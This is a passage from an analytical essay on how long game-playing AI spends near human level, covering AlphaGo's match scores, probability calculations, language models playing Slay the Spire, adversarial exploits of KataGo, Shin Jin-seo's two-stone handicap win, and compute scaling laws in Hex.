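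The stronger evidence is how long machines have taken in practice. Before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, Grace (2015) pointed out in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that chess programs had taken about four decades to get from beginner level to Kasparov's. Go programs were following a similar path, and backgammon programs had taken about two decades. Machine translation and self-driving cars also seemed to be improving gradually. The clearest exceptions were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. Grace concluded that general AI would probably also take some time to get from minimum-wage work to the level of an AI researcher.

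Grace also gave reasons why general AI might differ from chess programs, which gained 30 to 60 rating points from each doubling of hardware. A very rough calculation from the link between brain size and intelligence suggested that people would gain about 300 points from a doubling in brain size. Crossing the 2,050 points of the human chess range takes 34 doublings at 60 points each, but seven at 300. If AI methods came to benefit from extra hardware as much as brains seem to benefit from extra size, the crossing could be several times faster, though Grace left open whether they would.

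A reader commenting on the article also noted that the best chess players are both talented and highly trained, so much of the gap between a beginner and a champion may come from practice. Yudkowsky's argument was about differences in general intelligence, so the decades that machines spent within the human range in chess are weaker evidence against him if most of that range reflects training.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander tried to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument, which he had found convincing, with Grace's data. He thought mutations could explain why people differ, but not why the differences should be so large compared with the gap between people and mice.

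Alexander also considered whether the brain is simply badly suited to chess. Weak players might use very little of its power on the game, while strong players use much more. The ImageNet result fits this idea. Image programs took more than 14 years to match untrained people, who are very good at seeing, whereas chess programs could match human beginners almost as soon as they could play. But Alexander thought self-driving cars were a problem for the idea, because driving relies on abilities that people use all the time, yet the cars seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers.

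Another possibility was that machines are superhuman at some parts of a task and subhuman at others, so their average falls in the human range. This describes Deep Blue quite well, but Alexander found it surprising that the average would fall there so often.

Alexander thought the data best fitted the idea that humans are so far ahead of other animals that even the differences between people are large. He imagined a scale with mice at 10, chimpanzees at 20, the least able person at 50, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. A machine improving at a steady rate would then spend most of its time in the human range. He found such a large human lead hard to believe. He also found one implication less comforting. Evolution would have produced that lead quite quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design works.

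Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different ranges. Grace's figure of four decades covers the full range from beginner to champion, while Yudkowsky's figure of a week covers only AlphaGo's passing of the best players. In AI Impacts' list, programs for the quiz show Jeopardy! took two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beating the best human players. AI Impacts guessed that the full range was at least four times as wide, so crossing it would take at least a decade.

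Chess machines took about a fifth of the 40 years between 1957 and 1997 to go from beating their first grandmaster to beating Kasparov. In Go, getting from Fan Hui to Lee Sedol took little more than 1 percent of the time since 1987. Machines took decades to cross the full range in both games, as Grace said. AlphaGo crossed the top of the range in Go as fast as Yudkowsky said, but chess machines spent years there. The time machines spend at the top depends mostly on how fast the leading project is improving when it gets there, and that speed can't be inferred from the time spent on the rest of the range.

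### Atari games and Slay the Spire

Brundage found that AI was also roughly at human level in Atari video games for only a very short time, around 2014 and 2015. By March 2016, the median score across the games was well above 100 percent of the human score, and the mean was around 600 percent. The median is the better guide because very high scores in a few games can pull up the mean. The human scores came from a games tester rather than record holders, so programs had not necessarily passed the best human players.

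The language models of 2026 have improved just as quickly at Slay the Spire, a single-player card game in which the player builds a deck over a long series of fights and a single defeat ends the run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had language models play the game through a computer screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the easiest setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent.

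The result is very different at the hardest setting, where the best models win up to 20 percent of runs, according to Simon Chen's *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (2026). Mantell and Stewart estimate that top human players win 85 percent. If we treat the game as an opponent with a fixed rating, the gap between 20 and 85 percent is about 540 rating points, which is wider than the 400-point band around the champion.

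Harder settings work much like handicap stones. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) tested programs trained specifically for the game's sequel. They won about 80 percent of runs at the easiest setting and 8 percent at the hardest. By the same calculation, that is a difference of about 660 rating points, more than the value of the four stones AlphaGo gave its rivals. A forecast that a machine will "beat Slay the Spire" could therefore be right or wrong depending on the setting.

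The sequel, released in 2026, also helps test whether language models did well because they had read so much about the original, which is nearly a decade old. GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. That setting is easier than the original's, so the two games' win rates aren't directly comparable, but Mantell and Stewart take the result as a sign that the models did not rely only on what they already knew.

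Specially trained engines are further ahead. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes one that learned the original game from scratch by playing 13.8 million games in about a month on a single desktop computer. *AlphaDefect* (Qiyue Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) describes training a separate network for each of the sequel's six characters. The table compares win rates at the hardest standard setting.

| Player | Original game | Sequel |
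|---|---|---|
| Runs uploaded by people of all levels | – | 11–20% |
| Best language model | 20% | 35% |
| Specially trained engine | 90%, with one character | 68–80%, depending on the character |
| Top human players, estimated | 85% | 95% |

The figures for the sequel come from several versions of the game, so small differences mean little. Even so, the best language model is clearly within the human range, above the typical uploaded run and well below the top players. AlphaDefect is closer to the top players but has not reached their level. Amber Eye may have reached that level in the original game, but its 90 wins came from only 100 games, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 94 percent.

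Language models made a similar advance in Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. In Epoch AI's early experiments in 2026, they scored well below an expert. After the release of GPT-6 Astra later that year, the best models scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched top players. Games like this may make AI progress in general look faster than it is, because Epoch AI looks for games in which AI systems start out weak but nothing obvious prevents them from improving.

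## Whether a one-sided match result can be predicted

A machine that improves quickly spends little time near the champion's level, so a match between the two is likely to be one-sided. In March 2016, Yudkowsky predicted a one-sided match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol without predicting the winner. During the first game, while the result still seemed in doubt, he tweeted that the outcome that would surprise him most was "for either player to win by three games instead of four or five."

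His reason was that DeepMind had picked the date in advance instead of waiting until AlphaGo seemed barely good enough. AlphaGo was therefore unlikely to have improved by exactly the amount needed for a nearly even match.

### The chance of a close score

The argument has three premises: people were very unsure how strong AlphaGo would be in March, only a narrow range of strengths would produce a close match, and the match date did not depend on whether AlphaGo had reached that range.

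Suppose AlphaGo was equally likely to be 400 rating points above Lee Sedol or 400 points below him. Each player would then have an even chance of winning the match. But the stronger player would win about 91 percent of the games, so the chance of a 3–2 score would be only 7 percent.

The chances are easy to calculate for this match because the players had to complete all five games, even if one of them had already won three. White's 7.5 points of compensation also ruled out draws. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, gives both rules. If AlphaGo wins each game with probability p, and Lee Sedol with probability q = 1 − p, there are ten possible orders in which a given player can win exactly three games. That gives

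P(3–2 either way) = 10p³q² + 10p²q³ = 10p²q²

P(4–1 either way) = 5p⁴q + 5pq⁴

P(5–0 either way) = p⁵ + q⁵

The table applies these formulas to several rating gaps. The last two rows treat every gap within the range as equally likely. They illustrate the argument and do not represent anyone's stated beliefs.

| Rating gap between the players | 3–2 | 4–1 | 5–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 31% | 6% |
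| 100 points | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| 200 points | 33% | 41% | 25% |
| 400 points | 7% | 31% | 62% |
| Unknown, up to 300 points either way | 42% | 38% | 20% |
| Unknown, up to 1,000 points either way | 14% | 21% | 64% |

The figures for an unknown gap come from adding up the chance of a 3–2 score at every gap D and dividing by the width of the range. Under the Elo formula, p rises with D at a rate of pq × ln(10)/400. Over a very wide range, the total is therefore

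∫ 10p²q² dD = (4000/ln 10) ∫ p(1 − p) dp = 4000/(6 ln 10) ≈ 290 points

where p runs from 0 to 1. The chance of a 3–2 score is roughly 290 divided by the width of the range. A range of 1,000 points either way is 2,000 points wide, which gives about 14 percent.

Yudkowsky's forecast depends on how large the gap could be in either direction. If it could be up to 300 points, 3–2 is the most likely margin. 3–2 becomes the least likely margin only when the gap could reach about 440 points.

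The range depends partly on the speed of progress. Suppose a forecaster could be wrong by up to five years about when a machine will match the champion. At the old Go rate of 200 rating points a year, the machine's strength on any fixed date is uncertain by up to 1,000 points. At the chess rate of 50 points a year, it is uncertain by only 250 points, and a five-game match without draws would end 3–2 nearly half the time. The argument is therefore much stronger for Go than for chess.

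The published ratings allow a rough estimate for AlphaGo. The version that beat Fan Hui was about 360 points weaker than Lee Sedol when it had two seconds per move. If AlphaGo gained nothing from more time per move and improved at the old rate, it would have been about 280 points behind in March. If it gained as much from the extra time as Brundage expected, and improved as much as DeepMind's later figures show, it would have been about 600 points ahead. Treating every gap between those limits as equally likely gives a 30 percent chance of 3–2, 34 percent of 4–1 and 36 percent of 5–0. Yudkowsky was right that 3–2 was the least likely margin, but on this estimate it would hardly have been astonishing. The upper limit uses a figure that nobody outside DeepMind had at the time.

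As assumed above, DeepMind fixed the date before it knew how strong AlphaGo would be, but it knew that AlphaGo had already beaten a professional 5–0. It would probably not have offered a public match with a million-dollar prize if it had expected to lose every game. A large gap in Lee Sedol's favour was therefore less likely than an equally large gap in AlphaGo's favour. The estimate above also favours AlphaGo, giving it a 68 percent chance of winning the match.

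### Forecasts of the Lee Sedol match

In February, Lee Sedol predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0, or 4–1 at worst, according to Engadget's *Go's world champ expects Google AI to lose its big match*. He also considered AlphaGo only slightly weaker than himself, which doesn't fit that forecast. A player rated 100 Elo points above the opponent wins a five-game match 5–0 only about 11 percent of the time. The lead must be at least 280 points for 5–0 to be the most likely score.

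Lee Sedol's forecast was reasonable, though, against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. With a lead of 360 points, he would have had a 55 percent chance of winning 5–0 and a 35 percent chance of winning 4–1. His forecast didn't account for how much AlphaGo could improve in five months. The day before the match, he told reporters that the score might not be 5–0, because AlphaGo could imitate human intuition to some extent and he might lose a game through a human mistake. Yoon's *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m* also reports his view that machines would eventually beat people.

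Other experts were divided. In January, Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected several predictions. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had designed the draughts program Chinook, said he would bet on Lee Sedol because experience had mattered a lot in chess and draughts, though he thought AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50 percent chance. Toby Manning, who had refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, admitted that he had expected Fan Hui to win.

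A poll on a Go forum, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, asked for the score as well as the winner. Of 113 voters, 80 expected Lee Sedol to win, 23 chose AlphaGo and 10 thought the match too close to call. Eighty-two voters, or 73 percent, expected a score of 5–0 or 4–1 for either player, and only 21 expected 3–2. As a group, they were right about the margin but wrong about the winner. The votes are undated, so some people may have voted after the match started.

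People on public forecasting sites favoured AlphaGo. On 8 March, the day before the first game, the combined forecast on Good Judgment Open gave it a 65 percent chance of winning the match, and Metaculus gave it 64 percent. Both figures had been fairly stable for weeks. But Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with the best records in past forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo only about a 20 percent chance, and that he had bet money on the same side.

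When others pointed out the figures from the two sites, Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast there, whereas he had meant superforecasters. He found one forecast of that kind, but wasn't sure he had read it at the time. A sizeable group on Metaculus had put AlphaGo's chances at about 20 percent, although more than 80 percent of the site's forecasters had gone higher. The figures from the open sites show that forecasters in general did not expect AlphaGo to lose, but they don't show what the best forecasters thought. If Yudkowsky remembers his own bet correctly, he expected the wrong winner but forecast the margin correctly.

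A forecast of the winner gives very little information about the margin. Someone who was sure that AlphaGo was 57 rating points stronger could have made the 65 percent forecast, and should have put the chance of a 3–2 score at 59 percent. Someone who thought AlphaGo could be anywhere from 700 points weaker to 1,300 points stronger could have made the same forecast, but should have put the chance of a 3–2 score at only 14 percent. To test Yudkowsky's argument properly, the sites would have had to ask about the score.

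### The 4–1 result and the Kasparov Window

AlphaGo won the first three games against Lee Sedol, lost the fourth and won the fifth. This score fits the ratings in DeepMind's later paper, but DeepMind used the match itself to calculate them, so some agreement is to be expected. The ratings put the version that played Lee about 240 points above him. For a player with that lead, 4–1 is the most likely result, at 41 percent.

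The result agreed with Yudkowsky's forecast, but it is weak evidence that people should have been as uncertain as his argument assumes. A 4–1 score for either player has a 21 percent chance if the rating gap could be anything up to 1,000 points in either direction, a 38 percent chance if it could be anything up to 300 points, and a 31 percent chance if the players are equal. Five games also leave the true gap very uncertain. By a standard statistical test, a 4–1 win is compatible with AlphaGo being anywhere from 160 points weaker than Lee Sedol to more than 900 points stronger.

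The games looked much closer than the score. Hassabis described the first as neck and neck throughout, and commentators disagreed until late in the fifth about who was ahead. After the second game, Yudkowsky argued that how close the games looked was misleading. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, whether by half a point or by twenty, so Lee Sedol's chances could fall steadily while the territory on the board still looked even. Yudkowsky thought that Lee Sedol was probably far outclassed, and that AlphaGo might have won even after giving him a one-stone handicap. He compared people who thought they could spot AlphaGo's mistakes to people who thought they could see a profitable pattern in share prices with the naked eye.

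AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Lee Sedol then played a brilliant move, the 78th of the game, and AlphaGo replied with a visible mistake from which it never recovered. Hassabis told reporters that the loss would help his team find the program's weaknesses (Fortune, 2016).

Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that the game had at least partly invalidated it. He now thought AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its moves that looked stupid were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. That would put AlphaGo in the Kasparov Window, where a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still learn to exploit its flaws. He thought chess programs had left the window years earlier.

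Lee Sedol's play fits this description. Professionals quoted by Hassabis said that he tried difficult, provocative moves in the first game, played safe in the second and returned to his own style in the third. After he won the fourth, one commentator thought Lee could now read AlphaGo better and predicted a much closer final game. The final game was close, but AlphaGo won.

One loss can't show whether AlphaGo was in the window, though. A player with a steady 240-point lead would lose at least one game in five about two-thirds of the time. A much stronger program with a serious flaw that appeared in every fifth game would have the same average score, and therefore the same Elo rating. Unlike the steady player, the flawed program could give an opponent a large handicap and still win most of the time, and its results could suddenly get worse if opponents learned to trigger the flaw. The formulas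 above would then fail, because they assume that p stays the same from game to game.

AlphaGo's later results suggest that top professionals could still win some games against it in ordinary play for only a short time. Ten months after the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, which would be unlikely if it still lost as many as one game in twenty. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0.

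### Match scores in other games

The table below gives the machine's score first. It includes Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, and Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. Deep Blue lost its first match 2–4 and won its second 3½–2½.

| Game | Match | Score | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Chinook and Marion Tinsley, 1992 | 2–4, with 33 draws | Chinook had qualified through a tournament |
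| Draughts | Chinook and Tinsley, 1994 | 0–0, with 6 draws | Rematch, cut short by Tinsley's illness |
| Othello | The Moor and Hiroshi Inoue, 1980 | 1–5 | Exhibition |
| Othello | Logistello and Takeshi Murakami, 1997 | 6–0 | Exhibition, long after programs had become very strong |
| Chess | Deep Fritz and Vladimir Kramnik, 2002 | 4–4 | Sponsored exhibition |
| Chess | Deep Fritz and Kramnik, 2006 | 4–2 | Sponsored exhibition |
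| Go | AlphaGo and Fan Hui, 2015 | 5–0 | Private match, announced three months later |
| Go | AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, 2016 | 4–1 | DeepMind fixed the date in advance |
| Go | AlphaGo and Ke Jie, 2017 | 3–0 | DeepMind's own event |
| Poker | Claudico and four professionals, 2015 | Lost about 9 chips a hand over 80,000 hands | Public event set up by the program's university |
| Poker | Libratus and four professionals, 2017 | Won about 15 chips a hand over 120,000 hands | Second event, with a new program |
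| StarCraft II | AlphaStar and MaNa, 2018 | 5–0 | Private match, announced a month later |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar and MaNa, 2019 | 0–1 | Live exhibition game |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five and two professional teams, 2018 | 0–2 | One game against each, at the world championship |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five and the champions OG, 2019 | 2–0 | OpenAI's own event |
| Stratego | DeepNash and expert players, 2022 | 42–8 | Ranked games on a website |

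The first matches were seldom close, if a close match is one in which the loser takes at least 40 percent of the points, as in a 3–2 score. Among the seven games other than poker, only draughts had a close first match, in which Chinook scored 18½ points out of 39. In chess, the first match between a champion and a leading machine was Kasparov's 2–0 win over Deep Thought in 1989. If the 1996 match against Deep Blue is counted as the first instead, the loser still took only a third of the points. Poker has no comparable score, because players count chips. Claudico lost at a rate the professionals would regard as substantial, though luck matters so much in poker that even 80,000 hands left some doubt.

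Some of these matches were too short to be much evidence for anything, so the results support Yudkowsky less than they appear to. In a game without draws, a match between two equal players will end 2–0 half the time, and both the Deep Thought match and OpenAI Five's 2018 appearance consisted of two games. Stratego had no match against a champion, and DeepNash's 50 games were against many different opponents.

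Most of the close results come from draughts and chess. In both games, top players draw a large share of their games. Progress in chess was also slow, so machines spent years near the champion's level. In draughts, Tinsley won two-thirds of the decisive games in 1992 but only 53 percent of the points. A forecaster who expects a one-sided score should check how often strong players of that game draw.

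The list also depends on who chose the dates. DeepMind played Fan Hui and MaNa in private and announced the matches after winning them. Had it lost, it could have improved the program and tried again, and the public might never have heard of the first attempt. A list of announced matches will therefore contain too many one-sided wins for machines. OpenAI could not choose the date of the Dota 2 world championship in August 2018, and OpenAI Five lost both its games there. Eight months later, at an event OpenAI arranged, it beat the reigning champions 2–0.

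Other choices make close matches too common in the list. Sponsors can sell a match whose result is in doubt, so they arrange matches when the two sides seem roughly equal. Hardly anyone has paid a world chess champion to play an engine on even terms since 2006, because everybody knows the engine would win. If champions had kept playing engines every year, the list would now include about twenty more one-sided losses.

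Someone who counts only famous matches will also mostly find ones that machines won. Many people have heard of Deep Blue and AlphaGo, but very few remember that Inoue beat a computer 5–1 at Othello in 1980. The record is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, but with so few games and so many ways to choose among them, we can't use it to estimate how often a first match on a randomly chosen date would be close.

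### Attacks on Go engines

After 2017, people generally described the best Go programs as superhuman, and professionals kept losing to them. In January 2019, a Korean program called HanDol beat five top players in a row. The last was Shin Jin-seo, then 18 and South Korea's leading player. He told Aju News that his generation would find it difficult to win even if they worked hard.

Such results show that a program wins nearly all its games against people who play normally, but not that it will beat an opponent who has prepared specifically to exploit it. Researchers tested this by training a program solely to defeat KataGo, a freely available Go engine. Their program won with moves that, according to *Champion Model Is No Go*, even a middling human player could counter.

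The attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and an ordinary amateur can beat the attacking program. This is the rock-paper-scissors problem in rating theory, and no set of Elo ratings can fit all three results. KataGo's rating still predicts its results against professionals well, but it predicts the wrong winner against the attacking program.

KataGo misjudged whether certain nested or ring-shaped groups of stones were safe from capture. Its developers then trained it on the positions it had misjudged. The American Go teacher Nate Morse says in *Go Lives*, an interview with Lantz, that the obvious versions of the attack no longer work. He believes KataGo has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for a person to understand. Shin sometimes points out moves recommended by KataGo that he considers mistakes.

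Yudkowsky's Kasparov Window can therefore reopen. KataGo seemed well beyond it because no professional could beat it in an even game, but it had a flaw simple enough for people to learn to exploit. A match against a champion is a poor way to find such flaws, because a champion playing good, normal Go may never reach the positions where they appear.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 while receiving a two-stone handicap. Some headlines left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), which called the result a human triumph. Someone who read only those headlines might have concluded that people had caught up with Go engines, or that the engines had never been as strong as everyone thought.

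Two stones are a large advantage between players this strong. KataGo, playing White, received half a point of compensation instead of the usual 7.5. Morse puts Shin's starting lead at about 18 points, or one and a half free moves. The time limits also helped Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

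Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo. KataGo had played a very unusual third move. Morse says Shin took it as a sign that the program was trying to exploit him, so he played too defensively, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, which he lost.

Shin won the second game by 4½ points after nearly five hours. The same newspaper's report, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), called it the first win over KataGo in an official game, but made clear that Shin had a two-stone handicap. He chose a long, complicated opening sequence that fills a whole corner of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo's search treated the sequence as difficult for an opponent to play correctly, but Shin had memorised the correct replies by studying with KataGo.

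In the third game he avoided fighting and won by 11½ points, giving up only about seven points of his starting lead. Morse thinks Shin deliberately accepted some small losses to simplify the position, and found no clear mistake in his play. None of the games involved the attack on ring-shaped groups.

Most people in the Go world expected KataGo to win. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) relays a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap that a single win for Shin would have counted as a success. It also cites the newspaper Chosun Ilbo on KataGo's overwhelming record when giving professionals two stones. Shin had hoped to win all three games, but after the first game he thought even one win would be hard.

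There were good reasons to be pessimistic about the human player's chances. FineArt, another leading program, regularly gives professionals two stones in casual online games and, by Morse's estimate, wins about 90 percent of them. A player with a 10 percent chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three less than 3 percent of the time. Even a player with a 20 percent chance would do so only about one time in ten. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol said he had lost to an AI with a two-stone handicap after he retired.

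But the online games were a poor basis for predicting this match. Professionals play FineArt casually, with one minute per move, whereas Shin had hours to think and was playing for a large prize. Lee Sedol said he had barely managed to win when he had unlimited time and the AI had 20 seconds, the same limit that KataGo had against Shin. KataGo was also playing without its handicap mode. To train for that mode, one copy of the program plays against another that may simulate fewer future moves, and so learns aggressive moves that a weaker opponent will struggle to answer. Morse thinks the mode would have made the second game harder for Shin, and that KataGo might have won.

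The handicap and time limits also narrowed the gap between the two sides, which made a close score more likely. If the two sides win each game with probabilities p and q, the chance that a three-game match without draws ends 2–1 for either side is 3pq, or 75 percent for equal players. Lee Sedol and DeepMind had agreed to play even games on a fixed date, however large the gap turned out to be. The organisers of Shin's match could set terms that reduced the gap, so Yudkowsky's argument is weaker for a match of that kind.

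Three games are too few to show how even the terms were. Shin's 2–1 win is compatible with his having anywhere from about a 9 percent to a 99 percent chance of winning each game under these conditions. His chances without the handicap were certainly much lower. If KataGo is as far ahead of him as AlphaGo Zero was ahead of the professionals of 2017, by at least 860 rating points, he would win fewer than one in a hundred games without a handicap.

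A lead of 860 points could be worth only about two stones, even though four stones were worth at most 600 points in DeepMind's tests of older programs. This is probably because skill at Go has a limit. Morse believes KataGo is within one stone of perfect play, so no future program could give it a large handicap. Near that limit, both sides make so few mistakes that even a small advantage nearly always decides the game, and each stone is worth far more rating points than it is between amateurs. Before strong programs existed, Go players said that a top professional would need about three stones to play against God. They were about right if KataGo is two stones stronger than Shin and one stone short of perfect play.

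The rate for converting between handicap stones and rating points among weaker players is misleading when applied to KataGo and Shin. A forecaster using that rate might have expected KataGo to give four or five stones, based on its lead of hundreds of rating points over every human alone. Shin's win with two stones, taken alone, might have led the forecaster to expect him to do respectably in an even game.

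More matches may give a better measurement. Morse reports that the sponsors plan to hold one every year against the top-ranked player and want to make KataGo gradually harder to beat. Next year they may turn on its handicap mode and let it calculate during its opponent's turn, while keeping the two-stone handicap. If Shin wins again, they could reduce it to playing first without compensating White, which is worth about half a free move.

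## Whether progress in one game predicts progress in another

Matches between KataGo and Shin Jin-seo measure how far ahead machines are in Go, but they give no direct evidence about other games. People have still used results in one game to forecast progress in another. Three things might carry over, and the evidence differs for each. The first is the date of a milestone, in which case a win in chess would indicate when to expect one in Go. The second is the rate of improvement. The third is the method, in which case a program design that works in one game would also work in another.

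### Milestone dates and the number of possible positions

People often rank games by difficulty by counting their possible positions. News reports about AlphaGo often pointed out that Go has more positions than the universe has atoms. Plaat expects games with more positions to be generally harder, for people as well as computers. The table lists his estimates and the year a machine first matched the best human players or, for StarCraft, first beat a strong professional.

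| Game | Possible positions | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 10^18 | 1994 |
| Backgammon | 10^20 | 1992 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 1997 |
| Chess | 10^47 | 1997 |
| Go | 10^170 | 2016 |
| StarCraft | 10^1685 | 2018 |

The counts put the games in nearly the right order, but they are of little use for predicting dates. The count for chess is 10^29 times the count for draughts, yet programs became superhuman at chess only three years later. Extending a straight line through those two games gives a date of about 2010 for Go and about 2166 for StarCraft. If we date superhuman chess to 2006 instead, when an ordinary program passed Kasparov's record rating, the same method gives 2057 for Go.

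Other games don't follow this order. Stratego has 12 types of piece in two colours and 92 usable squares, so it has at most 25^92, or about 10^129, arrangements of pieces on the board, far fewer than Go. Yet *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports the first superhuman result in Stratego, nine years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Hex, in which each player tries to connect their two sides of the board, has at most about as many positions as Go on a board of the same size. According to *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, programs passed human players on large Hex boards only in 2020. For no-limit Texas hold'em, the estimates that Plaat cites run from 10^18 to 10^161, so it could rank level with draughts or nearly level with Go.

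Irpan (2016) objected to the whole idea in *The Blogging Gauntlet*, two months after the Lee Sedol match. His counterexample is a game in which two players take turns removing one or two rocks from a pile, and a player who can't move loses. The pile can be any size, so the game has infinitely many positions. But a player who always leaves a multiple of three rocks will win, and a program can do that in one line of code.

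Irpan argued that a game's difficulty depends on how well lessons from one position apply to others. He put the number of chess positions at 10^43. A program that looks at a billion of them has seen one in 10^34, so it would hardly matter if chess had 10^120 positions instead. Counting the pieces helps a player judge a vast number of chess positions, but moving a single stone in Go can change who is winning.

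Whether a game has good rules of thumb explains the gap between chess and Go better than the number of positions does, but it is harder to use in a forecast. Forecasters can estimate the number of positions in advance, but researchers often find out whether good rules of thumb exist only by trying to write a program for the game.

The counts matter more for solving a game, which means working out the result of perfect play. Even for that, van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) concluded that decision complexity, roughly the number of final positions a program must check to prove who wins from the start, matters more than these counts. Draughts has so few positions that Jonathan Schaeffer's team could prove in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw. But Chinook had won its title 13 years earlier without such a proof, so a forecast of when a game will be solved is a poor guide to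 when a machine will beat the champion.

Experts have done well at ranking games by how strong programs would become, without relying on a formula. *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Tsan-sheng Hsu, 2018) reproduces forecasts that Allis and colleagues made in 1990 for the year 2000. They expected programs to be clearly better than the best humans at draughts, Othello and backgammon, equal to the champion at chess, and still at amateur level in Go. All five forecasts were about right. The forecasters could already see how strong programs were in each game in 1990, which is more useful than knowing how many positions the game has.

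### Jones's experiment with Hex

Even before AlphaGo, Go programs gained about four times as many rating points per year as chess programs, so the yearly rate of improvement in chess did not predict the rate in Go. However, each doubling of compute added nearly the same number of points in both games, just over 70. A forecaster might therefore hope to measure this gain in an easy game and use it to predict progress in a hard one.

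Andy Jones tested a simple version of this idea in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex because changing the board size changes the game's difficulty. He trained about 200 neural networks by self-play on boards from three by three to nine by nine, using his own version of AlphaZero. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies during training and had them play about 700 million games to rate them.

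For each board size, Jones recorded the best rating reached with each amount of training compute. With very little compute, programs played no better than chance. Past a certain point their ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, until they reached perfect play, which he set at zero. On the rising part, his fitted relation is

R = 510·log₁₀(C) − 430·n − 4400

where R is the rating, C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the length of one side of the board. Setting R to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play:

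| Board | Training compute for perfect play |
|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 7 × 10^12 operations |
| 7 by 7 | 3.4 × 10^14 operations |
| 9 by 9 | 1.6 × 10^16 operations |

Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. A program with a tenth of that compute is rated 510 points below a perfect player and should score about 5 percent against one.

Jones then fitted the relation using only the smaller boards and accurately predicted the results on the larger ones. He measured the error on each board by residual variance, which is based on the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings. The error started small and fell exponentially as he added more board sizes to the fit.

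The relation also implies that doubling the compute adds about 154 rating points, enough to score 71 percent against the weaker program. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and compares it to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute, and the highest number wins. In that contest, ten times the compute gives odds of ten to one, or 400 rating points. The fitted figure is 510, so the comparison is only approximate.

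Hex is an easy case for this kind of prediction because the rules, training method and type of network were the same on every board, and one known number, the side length, described how much harder each board was. No such number describes the difference in difficulty between chess and Go. Jones also had a perfect player to anchor the ratings, and nobody changed the algorithm or the budget partway through. He warned that the smooth relation might be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

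Even in Hex, there is little reason to trust the fit far outside the range Jones tested. For a 19-by-19 board, it predicts that perfect play would need 4 × 10^24 operations, about 270 million times as many as on a 9-by-9 board. Jones needed just under three hours on one graphics card to reach perfect play at 9 by 9, so the larger board would take the same card more than 90,000 years. No perfect player exists for boards that large, so nobody could check the result directly.

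*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports the same kind of relation in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up their pieces. Ratings again rose with the logarithm of training compute, and also rose predictably with network size. Neumann and Gros pointed out that playing strength therefore follows a power law. If strength is defined so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths, a gain of 510 rating points for ten times the compute means that strength grows as compute to the power 1.275.

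The curve therefore has a similar shape in several games that programs learn by self-play, but its numbers may differ. Programs gained 154 points per doubling in Hex, about twice the figure for chess and Go. The comparison is loose, because Jones varied training compute, while the chess and Go records mostly reflect the computers that programs played on. Still, someone who used the Hex figure to forecast chess would have expected programs to improve about twice as fast as they did. To forecast progress in a new game, a researcher would first need to train a few small programs on it and measure that game's curve.

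### From Deep Blue's chess chips to AlphaZero

Deep Blue's design shows how little of a successful program may be useful elsewhere. According to Plaat, its evaluation had about 8,000 adjustable parts, which the team tuned with a database of master games. Grandmasters prepared its library of openings, and the program also had a database of endgames with five or six pieces. The custom chips that did most of the computation could evaluate only chess positions.

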